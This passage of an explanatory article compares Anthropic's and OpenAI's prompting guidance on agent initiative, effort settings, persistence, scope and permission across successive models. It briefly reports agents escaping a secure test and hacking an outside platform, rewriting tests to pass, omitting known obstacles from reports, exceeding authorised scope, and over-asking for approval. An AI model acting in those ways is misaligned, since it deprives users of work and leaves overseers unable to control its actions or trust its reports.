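| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | The API returns an error |

All four models default to high effort. On Opus 4.5, a developer can set the effort for the whole job and a separate budget for thinking. Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides when and how much to think. The effort setting makes it more or less likely to think.

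Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the model receives the effort level along with the prompt and has learned in training how to behave at each level. Effort therefore works more like an instruction than a limit that software enforces. Developers can no longer set a hard ceiling on thinking, but they now have some influence over tool calls. The only hard limit left is `max_tokens`.

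Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives some idea of how the effort levels affect token use. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched the best SWE-bench Verified score of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points more than Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer. If both percentages use the same baseline, Opus 4.5 used slightly more than twice as many tokens at the highest effort as at medium (52% of Sonnet 4.5's total versus 24%) to gain 4.3 points. Anthropic doesn't report how the number of tool calls changed.

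An older version of the documentation said effort controls "how eager Claude is about spending tokens" (Anthropic has since dropped the word "eager"). Eagerness to spend tokens differs from eagerness to act. At lower effort, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and to act without first explaining its plan. It reads fewer files, checks less of its work, and tends to ask the user for context instead of finding the answer itself.

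An operator therefore can't use effort to control how much an agent reads separately from how often it asks. With the login test, an agent at low effort may ask whether the dashboard was deliberate before searching the history that would have answered the question. An operator who wants both little reading and few questions has to request at least one of them in the prompt.

### Why effort is only a fallback

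OpenAI's advice for reducing GPT-5's eagerness starts with lowering the effort setting. For an overactive Opus 4.6, Anthropic recommends correcting the prompt first and lowering effort only if the model is still too aggressive.

Anthropic doesn't explain the order, but there is a good case for it. If the prompt contains "If in doubt, use the search tool," rewriting that rule affects only the searches. Lowering the effort may also reduce needless searches, but it leaves the faulty rule in place and reduces the thinking and checking that the operator wanted to keep.

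If Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8 reasons superficially about a hard problem, Anthropic recommends raising the effort setting "rather than prompting around it". These models follow the setting more strictly than Opus 4.6 did. At low and medium effort, they keep to what the user asked for. This limits unwanted additions, but the models may think too little about moderately complex tasks.

Adjusting the effort alone may not stop over-engineering on Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the model keeps to the request at low and medium effort, but it doesn't say this about higher settings, and it recommends starting at xhigh for coding and agents. Operators who follow that recommendation may still want some of the over-engineering block, after checking whether the model does extra work without it.

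### What effort leaves unsaid

Higher effort leads an agent to take more actions, but doesn't change which actions it may take. Deleting a database by mistake can take one short tool call, which uses very few tokens at any effort level. Low effort could make this mistake more likely, because the agent checks less beforehand and is less likely to announce its plan.

Claude Code has separate settings for effort and permissions, so a user can run an agent at xhigh effort and still require approval for its actions. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it raised Claude Code's default effort to xhigh and gave more customers access to auto mode, which it describes as a permissions option where Claude makes decisions on the user's behalf.

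It can be hard for an operator to write down exactly what an agent is authorised to do. In a test scenario described in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 announcement, an airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy flights, and the agent was supposed to refuse a request for one. Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the passenger to a different cabin and then changing the flight, since the policy allowed both steps. Anthropic considers this a legitimate solution, although the benchmark scored it as a failure. An airline that objected would have to forbid the combination explicitly, because changing the effort level wouldn't specify whether the workaround was acceptable.

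### Literal reading in Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results. Those models interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas Opus 4.7 takes them literally. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* advises users to reread their standing instructions, because the model may follow a casual "be brief" more precisely than earlier models did. It adds that users need to give an instruction only once, without emphasis.

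Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that the model reads instructions literally. It doesn't silently extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user didn't make. It reads more literally at lower effort.

If a user writes, "Check with me before you change the login test," and the agent then finds the same fault in the sign-up test, Opus 4.8 may change the sign-up test without asking. An earlier model might have guessed that the user wanted to approve that change too. The user can avoid this by stating the instruction's scope, as in "Check with me before you change any test in this project." Anthropic's example is "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one."

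A literal model may therefore go ahead where the operator assumed it would ask, even though it is less likely to do unrequested work. The reversibility block should still work fairly well, because it includes a general rule about actions that are hard to reverse as well as examples. The rule covers payments, for instance, although the examples don't mention them.

Operators also shouldn't rely on a reason alone to make Claude apply a rule to cases the rule doesn't name. Anthropic still recommends giving reasons, but it used to call Claude "smart enough" to generalize from them and now says only that Claude "can generalize from the explanation". An operator who forbids edits to the build folder can easily add "or to any other generated files".

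A better model can look worse at code review if it takes instructions literally. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 finds more bugs than earlier models did. But if the prompt includes "don't nitpick", it may investigate just as thoroughly and then leave out the bugs it considers minor. Suppose a project has 12 bugs. An older model finds 8 and reports 7, largely ignoring the instruction. Opus 4.8 finds 10 but reports 5, so its report covers 42% of the project's bugs, compared with 58% for the older model.

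Anthropic suggests telling the model to report everything it finds, with its confidence and an estimate of severity, and filtering the list in a later step. If the operator wants only one step, the prompt should set a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour or a failed test, because a word like "important" leaves too much to the model's judgment.

Both models also tend to reason rather than call tools, and they start fewer subagents by default. An operator who deleted the tool instructions that made Opus 4.6 overactive might find that Opus 4.7 answers from the information it already has. To get more tool use, Anthropic recommends describing when and why to use the tool, or raising the effort level. A rule such as "Search the history when the test and the code disagree" would suit either model, but the right amount of emphasis changes with each release.

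Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) still advises users to treat Claude as an engineer to whom they delegate work, rather than a partner they guide line by line. Because the model guesses less, the first message needs more detail, including the task's purpose, constraints, relevant files and a test for completion. For the login test, a user could write, "The new dashboard is deliberate. Update the login test to match, leave the login code alone, and stop when the whole test suite passes."

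Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* repeats the warning about literal instruction following from the Opus 4 guidance in almost the same words. But Sonnet 5 uses tools and checks its own work more readily than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, so a model can read instructions literally and still be very active.

### The older advice to ask for more

On its general page, Anthropic still recommends asking for an analytics dashboard with "as many relevant features and interactions as possible". It repeats the example in a list for developers moving from older models. Later in that list, Anthropic tells them to reduce any prompting against laziness, because the Claude 4.6 models are more proactive.

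The two pieces of advice are compatible, because in both cases the user decides how far the work should go. If a user asks for many features, adding them doesn't exceed the request, and the over-engineering block still forbids needless abstractions in the code behind them. The two conflict if an operator puts both in the system prompt, because Claude would then have to go beyond the basics on every task without adding anything the user didn't ask for.

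The page gives developers little help in choosing between its warning about over-engineering and its dashboard advice. Anthropic names Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the warning, but lists the dashboard advice among techniques for all current models. That includes Opus 4.6, though Anthropic doesn't report testing the dashboard request on that model. Developers using Opus 4.6 would probably do better to name the features they want, as the same list also suggests.

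## OpenAI's guidance from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's advice on initiative changed direction about as often as Anthropic's did. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the company published guides to seven successive models or model families. Some of the advice was for agents that quit early, and some for agents that did too much.

| Model | Tendency OpenAI described | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
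| GPT-5.1 | May end long tasks early | A persistence block with a strong bias towards action |
| GPT-5.2 | Takes more tool actions than GPT-5.1 and may build more than the design needs | Limits on scope |
| GPT-5.4 | Sticks with long tasks but may skip prerequisites or miss items | Rules for when to proceed, when to ask and what counts as complete |
| GPT-5.5 | Reads prompts literally and thoroughly | Short prompts that define the outcome and when to stop |
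| GPT-5.6 | Can be proactive and persistent | A short policy on what each kind of request authorises |
| GPT-6 Astra | Asks more questions and may stop to wait for the answer | Permission to infer the task's scope and prepare work before asking |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May propose a next step and wait | Instructions to take routine steps itself |

### Persistence for GPT-5.1, limits for GPT-5.2

GPT-5.1 uses far fewer tokens than GPT-5 on easy requests, but on long tasks it may stop before the solution is complete. To correct this, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) includes a block called `solution_persistence`, which goes further than the persistence block for GPT-5. The agent should be "extremely biased for action" and make the change even when the user's intent is somewhat ambiguous. If the user asks "should we do x?" and the answer is yes, the agent should also do x.

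Under that last rule, an agent takes a request for advice as permission to act. A user who asks "should we drop the old customer table?" may only want an opinion, but an agent that thinks the answer is yes would delete the table. The block makes no exception for actions that are hard to undo, so it suits only products where every action is easy to reverse.

The same guide has a more precise stop condition. For medium or large tasks, the agent keeps a list of two to five milestones in a planning tool, and it may not end its turn while any of them is pending or in progress. It can cancel or defer a milestone if it gives a brief reason, an option that the persistence block lacks. An operator can also program the harness to check the list for open items, whereas software can't easily check whether an agent has persisted "until the task is fully handled".

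A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* warned that the new model took additional tool actions in interactive work and could write more code than a simple design called for. The sample instruction tells the agent to implement "EXACTLY and ONLY what the user requests". The agent should mention any other work that needs doing as optional. For example, an agent fixing the login test could report that the session code is untidy without rewriting it.

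OpenAI told developers that they could keep the GPT-5.1 persistence block, but it fits badly with the new limits. Under the older block, an agent should resolve an ambiguous request by making the change, whereas under the new one it should choose "the simplest valid interpretation", which for the question about the login test is probably an explanation. Under another block, the agent should ask up to three clarifying questions or set out two or three interpretations. Under the web research block, it should ask no clarifying questions and instead cover everything the user might plausibly have meant.

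Each rule makes sense for some product. An agent can cover two readings of a research question in a few extra paragraphs, but a coding agent can't sensibly make the login code go to two different pages. An operator should pick the rule that suits the product and leave out the rest.

### GPT-5.4 and the reversible next step

By March 2026, OpenAI was describing a model that tended to stay with long tasks and retry when something failed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* includes a follow-through policy that depends on the consequences of the next step. If the user's intent is clear and the step is reversible and low-risk, the agent should proceed without asking. It should ask permission in three situations:

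- The step is irreversible.
- The step has effects outside the conversation, such as sending, purchasing or deleting something.
- The agent lacks sensitive information, or a choice that would materially change the outcome.

The GPT-5 guide recommended different thresholds for different tools but gave no sample wording, which this policy largely supplies. The policy also works well for the login test. Whether the colleague meant to add the dashboard would materially change the fix, so an agent that can't find out from the project should ask.

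OpenAI also revised the GPT-5.1 persistence block for coding and dropped the rule about "should we do x?" The agent should still assume that the user wants code changes unless the user asks for a plan, asks a question about the code or is brainstorming. "Can you look at why the login test fails?" is a question about the code, so the agent should explain the failure without changing any files.

For long lists of work, OpenAI says the agent should treat the task as incomplete until it has covered every item or marked it "[blocked]" and stated what is missing. If 3 of 40 invoices have no purchase order, the agent can process 37 and list the other 3 as blocked. The persistence instructions for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did not provide for blocked items. When a search returns nothing, the agent should try one or two other approaches before reporting that it found nothing.

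Agents sometimes stop early because of the software around the model. GPT-5.4 can send short updates such as "I'll inspect the logs" before it calls a tool, and a field called `phase` marks each message as commentary or as the final answer. If a developer's code resends the conversation history without that field, an update can be mistaken for a final answer and the task may end there. A developer whose agent stops after announcing a plan should check the `phase` field before writing a stronger persistence instruction.

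OpenAI presented reasoning effort as the simplest way to adjust GPT-5's eagerness, but for GPT-5.4 it calls effort a "last-mile" control and recommends adding rules for completeness, verification and persistent tool use before raising it. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* advises leaving prompts unchanged if they are already short, explicit and limited to a clear task. Otherwise, it recommends adding one or two prompt blocks and confirming that each is "doing real work instead of adding noise".

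### Outcome-first prompts for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI advised against carrying prompts over unchanged. *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and start from the smallest prompt that still meets the product's requirements. The model interprets prompts "in a literal and thorough manner", so if an old prompt lists eight steps, it may carry out all eight on a task that needs two.

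OpenAI says older prompts spelled out the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the same detail can add noise, rule out better approaches and make answers mechanical. It advises developers to describe the result they want and let the model choose how to reach it. For complex prompts, the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests an outline that includes headings for the goal, success criteria (what must be true before the final answer), constraints and stop rules (when to retry, fall back, ask or stop), but none for steps.

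Suppose an operator has written this prompt for an agent that deals with failing tests (the example is invented):

> First open the failing test. Then open the code it tests. Then read the last ten changes to that code. Then list every possible cause. Then edit the code, run the whole test suite and explain each step to the user.

If a user asked why the login test fails, a literal and thorough model would edit the login code, even though the user asked only for a reason and the test itself may be out of date. The colleague's dashboard could disappear again. Even if the failure came from a misspelt name in the test, the agent would read ten old changes first. The prompt also doesn't cover cases where the whole suite fails for an unrelated reason.

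An outcome prompt for the same agent might read:

> **Goal:** Find out why the test fails. Fix it if the user asked for a fix.
>
> **Success criteria:** The report includes the cause and the evidence for it. After a fix, the failing test and closely related tests pass.
>
> **Constraints:** Leave unrelated code alone. Change what a test expects only if the user or the project's history shows that it is out of date.
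>
> **Stop rules:** If you can't tell whether the test or the code is right, report what you found and ask. If an unrelated failure blocks the work, report it and stop.

The agent now has a reason to search the history when working on the login test, because it needs evidence of the cause, but not when correcting a misspelt name. The new prompt is longer because it includes a description of a good result, which the operator had never written down. Real system prompts are more likely to get shorter, because their procedures can run to several pages.

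An agent can also meet badly chosen criteria in ways the operator didn't want. If the only criterion were that the test passes, the agent could rewrite the test, the kind of cheating Zhong and colleagues measured in GPT-5. The constraint on changing tests is meant to prevent this.

OpenAI still recommends prescribing steps when the exact path matters. For example, a bank's agent must check a customer's identity before discussing the account. OpenAI also recommends reserving words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions. For matters of judgement, such as when to search or ask, it recommends decision rules that state the relevant condition.

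OpenAI's example is a customer-service agent that should resolve an issue "end to end". It succeeds if it decides eligibility from the policy and the account data, completes any permitted action before replying, and reports what it did and what blocked it. If evidence is missing, it should ask for "the smallest missing field". Under that rule, the NewTelco agent from the GPT-4.1 guide could have asked for a phone number instead of inventing one.

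### Retrieval budgets and a fresh test of effort

A retrieval budget for GPT-5.5 is a rule about when to search again, with no fixed number of searches. For an ordinary question, the agent runs one broad search with a few distinctive keywords and answers if the top results give enough support. OpenAI lists five reasons for searching again:

- The results don't answer the main question.
- A required fact, such as a date, an owner or an ID, is missing.
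- The user asked for a comparison or exhaustive coverage.
- The agent has to read a particular document or record.
- The answer would otherwise contain an important claim without support.

The agent shouldn't search again just to improve its phrasing or add examples. If a user asks who owns the billing service and the first search finds only a team name, a second search for the owner is justified, but a search for the team's history isn't.

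This budget is less likely than the two-call cap for GPT-5 to cut off a search that would have answered the question, but it has no upper limit. If no document the agent can reach contains the answer, the first reason for searching again, that the results don't answer the main question, will always apply. OpenAI also suggests that the agent check after every result whether it can now answer, but in this case the check will never end the search. An operator can prevent endless searching with a stop rule such as "After four searches, report what is still missing", backed by a counter in the harness.

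Reasoning effort also needs retesting. The default rose from "none" in GPT-5.4 to "medium" in GPT-5.5, so a developer who relied on the default and changed only the model's name got more reasoning. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 had the opposite effect. Because GPT-5.5 does well with fewer reasoning tokens, OpenAI advises trying low and medium again before moving higher.

As with GPT-5, more effort can make results worse if instructions conflict, stopping criteria are weak or access to tools is open-ended. The operator should fix the stopping rule before adjusting the effort.

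### GPT-5.6 and what a request authorises

OpenAI published no scores for its outcome-first prompts, but in July 2026 it published some for shorter prompts. *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66% in a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents. The reduction in tokens is large enough to make trimming worth a try, but OpenAI describes the ranges as "directional" and doesn't explain how it chose the sample or what it removed from each prompt. It recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and repeating the same tests.

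GPT-5.6 can be proactive and persistent, so OpenAI suggests defining how much action each request authorises. Its sample policy has three parts:

| Type of request or action | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Answer, explain, review, diagnose or plan | Inspect the material and report, without making changes |
| Change, build or fix | Make the requested local changes and run safe checks without asking |
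| External writes, destructive actions, purchases or a material expansion of scope | Get confirmation first |

This is probably the most useful short policy in any of OpenAI's guides, because it covers both what the user asked for and what the action could damage. Anthropic spread similar rules over several blocks. Under OpenAI's policy, an agent should respond to the question about the login test by diagnosing the problem and reporting it. If the user writes "fix the login test", the agent should make the edit and run the test, but it must ask before rewriting the session handling, since that expands the scope. It must also ask for confirmation before deleting old branches, even when the user has explicitly told it to delete them.

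OpenAI advises stating each rule once. Repeating "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions that the user expects, presumably because the model treats asking as a general preference. Such repetition builds up easily when several people edit the same prompt.

Developers coming from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 should test their current effort setting and the next one down. In its later guide for builders, OpenAI quotes Izzy Miller of Hex, a data-analysis company, who got the best results at low effort. Miller said the model "didn't chase bad leads" and recognised when the data wasn't there. This is one customer's experience, which OpenAI chose to publish, but the test is easy to repeat.

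### GPT-6 Astra and its questions

GPT-6 Astra, released two months after GPT-5.6, needed encouragement again because it readily asked questions. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Eric Provencher, who helps maintain the guidance on skills in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes the drawback for people used to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model: Astra may finish a first version and come back for a review while there is still work to do.

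OpenAI had good reason to want a more careful model. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra went beyond its authorised scope far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra questions may be a side effect of training the model to respect those limits, although OpenAI doesn't make that connection.

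OpenAI offers three prompts for operators who want fewer interruptions. Under the first, the agent should infer the task's scope from the instructions and earlier conversation, and persist until it reaches the user's goal. It may work in a separate copy of the project, resolve conflicts between versions and draft changes for review, but it may not take "clearly destructive or irreversible" steps on its own.

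The second prompt is for requests phrased as questions or wishes. The agent should treat "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work, and shouldn't reply with a plan, an offer or a bare "Yes". This leaves the login request partly ambiguous. Even read as an instruction, "Can you look at why the login test fails?" only calls for an explanation. But the prompt also forbids "helpful enough" solutions that don't fully satisfy the task, which could lead the agent to attempt a repair. Operators who want only a diagnosis can add the first rule of the GPT-5.6 policy.

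The third prompt tells the agent to put questions to the user later, after it has finished all the authorised work needed to make its proposal concrete and reviewable. An agent updating a website would write the new page, test it and prepare the release, then ask whether to publish, so the user can judge the finished page instead of a description. With the login test, the agent could prepare the change to the test and ask whether the dashboard is deliberate, and because the change is only one line, almost no work is wasted if the answer is no.

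This works less well when preparation takes a lot of work. An agent could spend three hours building a concrete, reviewable report on the wrong market. For long jobs, an operator could tell the agent to ask early about any choice that would make most of the work useless if it were wrong.

According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question in Codex and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. Because such a question doesn't stop the work, the earlier calculation implies that asking is justified at lower levels of doubt.

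Astra tests small coding changes heavily, so OpenAI suggests a separate instruction to run the checks appropriate to a change and repeat or broaden them only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns.

### Pauses caused by skill files and AGENTS.md

Some of Astra's questions come from instructions outside the system prompt. A skill file contains guidance for a particular kind of task, such as changing a database, and the agent loads the file when a task seems to match the file's description. An AGENTS.md file contains instructions that apply whenever an agent works on a project. OpenAI warns that Astra can be more sensitive to both kinds of file than earlier models were, and that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file may make Astra pause before the work is done. OpenAI "strongly" recommends auditing all such files.

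According to Provencher, these files can contain too many stops because people often responded to an earlier model acting without permission by adding strong instructions to ask first. Astra follows these instructions closely and may stop where the user would be happy for it to continue. A rule that requires a review after the first implementation has a similar effect. Provencher recommends deciding in advance what counts as complete and giving permission for specific workflows known to be safe. The sample text for AGENTS.md explains that the local tests use disposable data and can't reach the live system, so the agent may run them and fix related failures without asking each time. Like Cursor's note that users can reject edits, this tells the agent that a mistake would do little harm.

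The clean-up is harder in shared projects because contributors may use different models, and guidance that helps the smaller Luna may hinder Astra. For example, deleting a reminder to run the tests could improve one person's agent but make a colleague's worse.

OpenAI suggests telling the agent that if a skill leads it to ask for confirmation, stop or depart from the user's intent, it should link to the skill's file, quote the instruction and explain how it applies. The agent should also separate what the skill explicitly requires from its own interpretation. The operator can then change an explicit rule such as "Get approval before every edit", or clarify which actions need care if the agent read "Be careful with customer data" as a requirement to ask.

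A model can be wrong about why it paused, and another instruction may have contributed, but the operator can at least open the file and check the quotation. OpenAI recommends this prompt for applications that load AGENTS.md as well, but the prompt refers only to skill files, so an operator should add AGENTS.md by name.

OpenAI also supplies a rule that explicit user instructions override a skill. This is sensible for preferences about style or method, but riskier if a company keeps its approval rules in skills, because a user could override "Get a second person's approval before changing the payroll database" with "Just do it". In the GPT-5.4 guide, user instructions could override defaults on tone and initiative, but not constraints on safety, privacy or permission. An operator using the newer rule should keep that exception and enforce the most important approvals in the harness.

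### The instruction against warnings

The third initiative prompt ends by instructing the agent not to introduce "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers, approval flows, or safety/compliance checklists due to hypothetical risk". This instruction deserves more caution than the rest of the prompt, but it addresses a real problem. A user who wants a script to rename holiday photos doesn't need a compliance checklist, and a user who has to approve twenty harmless steps may stop reading the requests before a harmful one arrives.

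But any risk is hypothetical until something goes wrong, and users rarely know which warnings to request. The sentence also groups warnings with approval steps, although an approval step stops the work and a warning takes only a moment to read. If reading a one-line warning costs the user $0.05 and would lead them to catch a wrong order that costs $40 to fix, the warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.125%.

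The first prompt makes an exception for destructive or irreversible steps. Under the third, the agent should still get approval before it deploys a change, writes to an external application, merges code or publishes a site. The second has no exception of its own. An operator who used it alone would be telling the agent to treat "can you do something about the old branches?" as an order, with no instruction to check before deleting any branches.

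Even together, the exceptions leave gaps. The first applies only to actions that are "clearly" destructive or irreversible. Making a shared folder public may not qualify, because the agent can quickly reverse the setting, but strangers may have read the files by then. The third prompt also lets the agent act without asking where the task "strongly implied" permission, and a message such as "we need this release out today" could be enough to imply permission to deploy. In both cases, a short warning would give the user a chance to object.

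Operators can keep most of the benefit by replacing the sentence with a narrower one, such as "Leave out generic warnings, but mention any specific risk that affects this task." They should also put the exception for destructive and irreversible actions next to the instruction to act, so people copy both together.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*.

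The new model still tends to hold back. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. If the agent is about to end its turn with a plan, a suggestion or a routine question, the sample prompt tells it to do the work itself instead, provided it has authorisation. It should stop to clarify only if the scope has changed significantly, something concretely blocks it, the user has to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. Here the exceptions are in the same block as the encouragement to act. OpenAI has also dropped the sentence against warnings, and instead tells the agent to flag its assumptions and decisions to the user.

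Developers can also give GPT-6.2 a tool for asking questions while it continues with other work, as Astra does in Codex. Search Engine Journal points out that the tool isn't built into OpenAI's interface, so developers have to define it and show its questions to the user.

Letting an agent proceed on its assumptions is safe only if it reports them fully, and GPT-6.2 has a weakness in reporting. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models resembled GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A user may therefore read that a task is complete without learning that one of its checks never ran. An operator can require a list of blockers in every final report, as OpenAI's customer-service example for GPT-5.5 does, and have the harness compare that list with its record of failed tool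 calls.

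## Anthropic's guidance for Claude Fable 5 and its successors

Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, sometimes does things nobody requested and sometimes stops before doing what the user asked. OpenAI mostly described each of its models as having only one of these faults.

### Too much and too little in one model

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives two examples of unrequested actions: drafting an email and making "defensive" backup branches in git. A spare branch does little harm, but someone has to notice and delete it. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) similarly found, after two days with the model, that it would use almost any available trick to reach its goal.

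The opposite fault can appear late in long sessions. The model may write "I'll now run X" without attaching a tool call, a problem OpenAI also tried to prevent in GPT-4.1, or ask for permission when it already has enough to proceed. Anthropic calls these cases rare and says that replying "continue" is enough to restart the work, but someone has to be there to reply. *Vibe Check* (Parrott and Shipper, 2026) reports that the next model, Fable 5.1, ran for days at a time on coding problems. If a run like that stops late in the evening, it may sit idle until the user returns in the morning.

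An agent can commit both faults in a single run, for example by creating a backup branch that nobody wanted and then stopping to ask whether it should make the edit the user requested. Three later Anthropic guides, *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, describe variations on these faults.

| Model | Does too much | Stops too soon |
|---|---|---|
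| Fable 5 | Drafts emails, makes backup branches, tidies code at higher effort | Rarely, deep into long sessions |
| Opus 5 | Adds steps, repeats checks | Not described as a problem |
| Fable 5.1 | Fixes nearby code, adds too many test files | On complex jobs that run without a user |
| Fable 5.2 | Starts more subagents than the task needs | On long tasks, more often at low and medium effort |

The smaller models have related problems. Anthropic's guide to Haiku 5.5 covers early stopping in long agent prompts, and Anthropic lists "initiative and scope" among the ways Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5. Operators who move from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 should therefore retest both when the agent acts and how far it goes.

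### When the user only describes a problem

To keep Fable 5 from taking unrequested actions, Anthropic advises operators to state the agent's boundaries. In the sample text, "the deliverable is your assessment" when the user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking out loud. The agent should report its findings, then stop until the user asks for a fix.

The question "can you look at why the login test fails?" falls under this rule. The agent can still run the test, read the login code and search the project's history, but it should end with an explanation. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 would lead to the same behavior, but OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-6 treats "can you..." as an instruction to do the work.

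The assessment rule is narrower than Anthropic's older `do_not_act_before_instructions` block, which keeps the agent from acting whenever the user's intent is ambiguous. "Tidy up the login tests" is vague about what to tidy, but it requests a change, so the rule doesn't stop the agent from starting.

Many people who tell a colleague "the login test is failing again" would expect the colleague to fix it, but under the rule they get a diagnosis and have to send a second message to get the fix. In a product where people report bugs this way and review every edit, the operator could reasonably tell Claude to treat bug reports as requests for fixes and apply the rule only to questions.

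Operators also need to check the rest of the prompt for conflicting instructions. If a prompt contains both this rule and the older `default_to_action` block, which Anthropic still offers for current models, an agent could justify either fixing the login test or leaving it alone.

According to the same sample text, before the agent restarts, deletes or reconfigures anything, it should check that the evidence supports that specific action, because a familiar symptom can have an unfamiliar cause. For example, a restart may have fixed an unresponsive service last month, but if the cause this time is a full disk, a restart won't help and may lose the requests waiting in memory. The check matters even when the user has authorised a repair, because the diagnosis may still be wrong.

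### One short instruction in place of a list

Anthropic says Fable 5 follows instructions well enough that a brief instruction can replace a list of named behaviours. Under Anthropic's 44-word sample instruction about pausing, the agent should pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. It should then ask and end the turn, "rather than ending on a promise".

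Anthropic's reversibility block for Opus 4.6 named commands and operations. The shorter instruction has no examples, so it relies more on the model to judge what is irreversible. It should cover a payment or a missing password even if the operator didn't think of them. But an agent could misjudge an action such as making a folder public, so operators should still name the few actions that would do serious damage in their product.

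Anthropic also says that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse, so developers should consider removing instructions if the model does better without them. Anthropic doesn't always follow this advice itself. Its prompt to stop Fable 5 from tidying code at higher effort is a slightly shortened version of its earlier prompt against over-engineering, and still lists the unwanted additions one by one.

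A persistence instruction doesn't remove every cause of early stopping. In very long sessions, Fable 5 may suggest starting a new session or cut its own work short, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown where possible. But Liu and colleagues got better research results from Gemini 2.5 Pro by telling it how many tool calls it had left, so operators should test a visible budget on their own model before assuming that it helps or hurts.

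### Telling the model that nobody is watching

Fable 5.1 can stop early on complex jobs that run without a user. It may describe what it would do next instead of doing it, or ask "Shall I apply this?" about a change the user has already requested. Anthropic recommends adding two blocks to the system prompt, and says the first keeps most of the effect if there's room for only one.

The first block is about 230 words long. It begins by telling the model that it is operating autonomously and that asking for permission will halt the work, because the user "is not watching in real time" and can't reply until the task is over. The model should proceed with reversible actions that follow from the original request. Before ending its turn, it should check its last paragraph. If that paragraph is a plan, a question or a promise about work not yet done, the model should do the work now, including retrying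 after errors and finding missing information itself.

According to Anthropic, much of the effect comes from the statement that the user isn't watching, and developers should keep it as written. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the statement probably matters because a question causes a longer delay when the user is away. An agent that asks before editing a file usually delays the user by a few seconds, but if nobody will answer until morning, the question holds up the whole job. In the earlier calculation, that delay was enough to rule out asking about an edit the user could easily undo.

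A plain "don't ask for permission" would discourage the same question, but the model would have to guess how far the instruction extends. A model told that the user is away can also infer that it should look for a missing file itself, and that its final report must make sense to somebody who saw none of the work. Cursor similarly told GPT-5 that users could reject its edits.

The statement should be true, though, because if a user is present, the block makes the agent guess at things it could have settled in seconds by asking. Anthropic says that stopping to ask suits pair programming and other work where a person stays involved. For a product whose users come and go, the harness could add the block when a user starts an overnight run. The API lets developers send a new system message partway through a conversation, so they don't have to rewrite the original prompt.

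### How the exceptions limit the block

The exceptions limit the first block's permission to act. The agent should stop for destructive actions and for real changes of scope that the user must decide on. It may also end its turn if it needs input that only the user can provide. The block repeats the assessment rule, this time labelled as an exception.

Anthropic had put these limits in separate samples for Fable 5. Its reminder for autonomous work with that model included the check on the last paragraph, but not the assessment rule or an explicit instruction to stop before destructive actions. An agent with only that reminder might explain why the login test fails and then edit the code, because its last paragraph was an analysis. The Fable 5.1 block gives it a clear reason to stop after the explanation.

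The short pausing instruction for Fable 5 covers "a destructive or irreversible action", but the Fable 5.1 block says to stop only for destructive actions or scope changes, which leaves a new gap. An email to four hundred customers, for example, destroys nothing and may well be within the task's scope, but it can't be undone. The second block does require approval for "risky" actions, so an operator who leaves it out to save space also loses that protection. Anthropic suggests adding a sentence after the opening one to list any specific confirmations a product needs. "Ask before sending messages, making payments or publishing anything" would close most of the gap.

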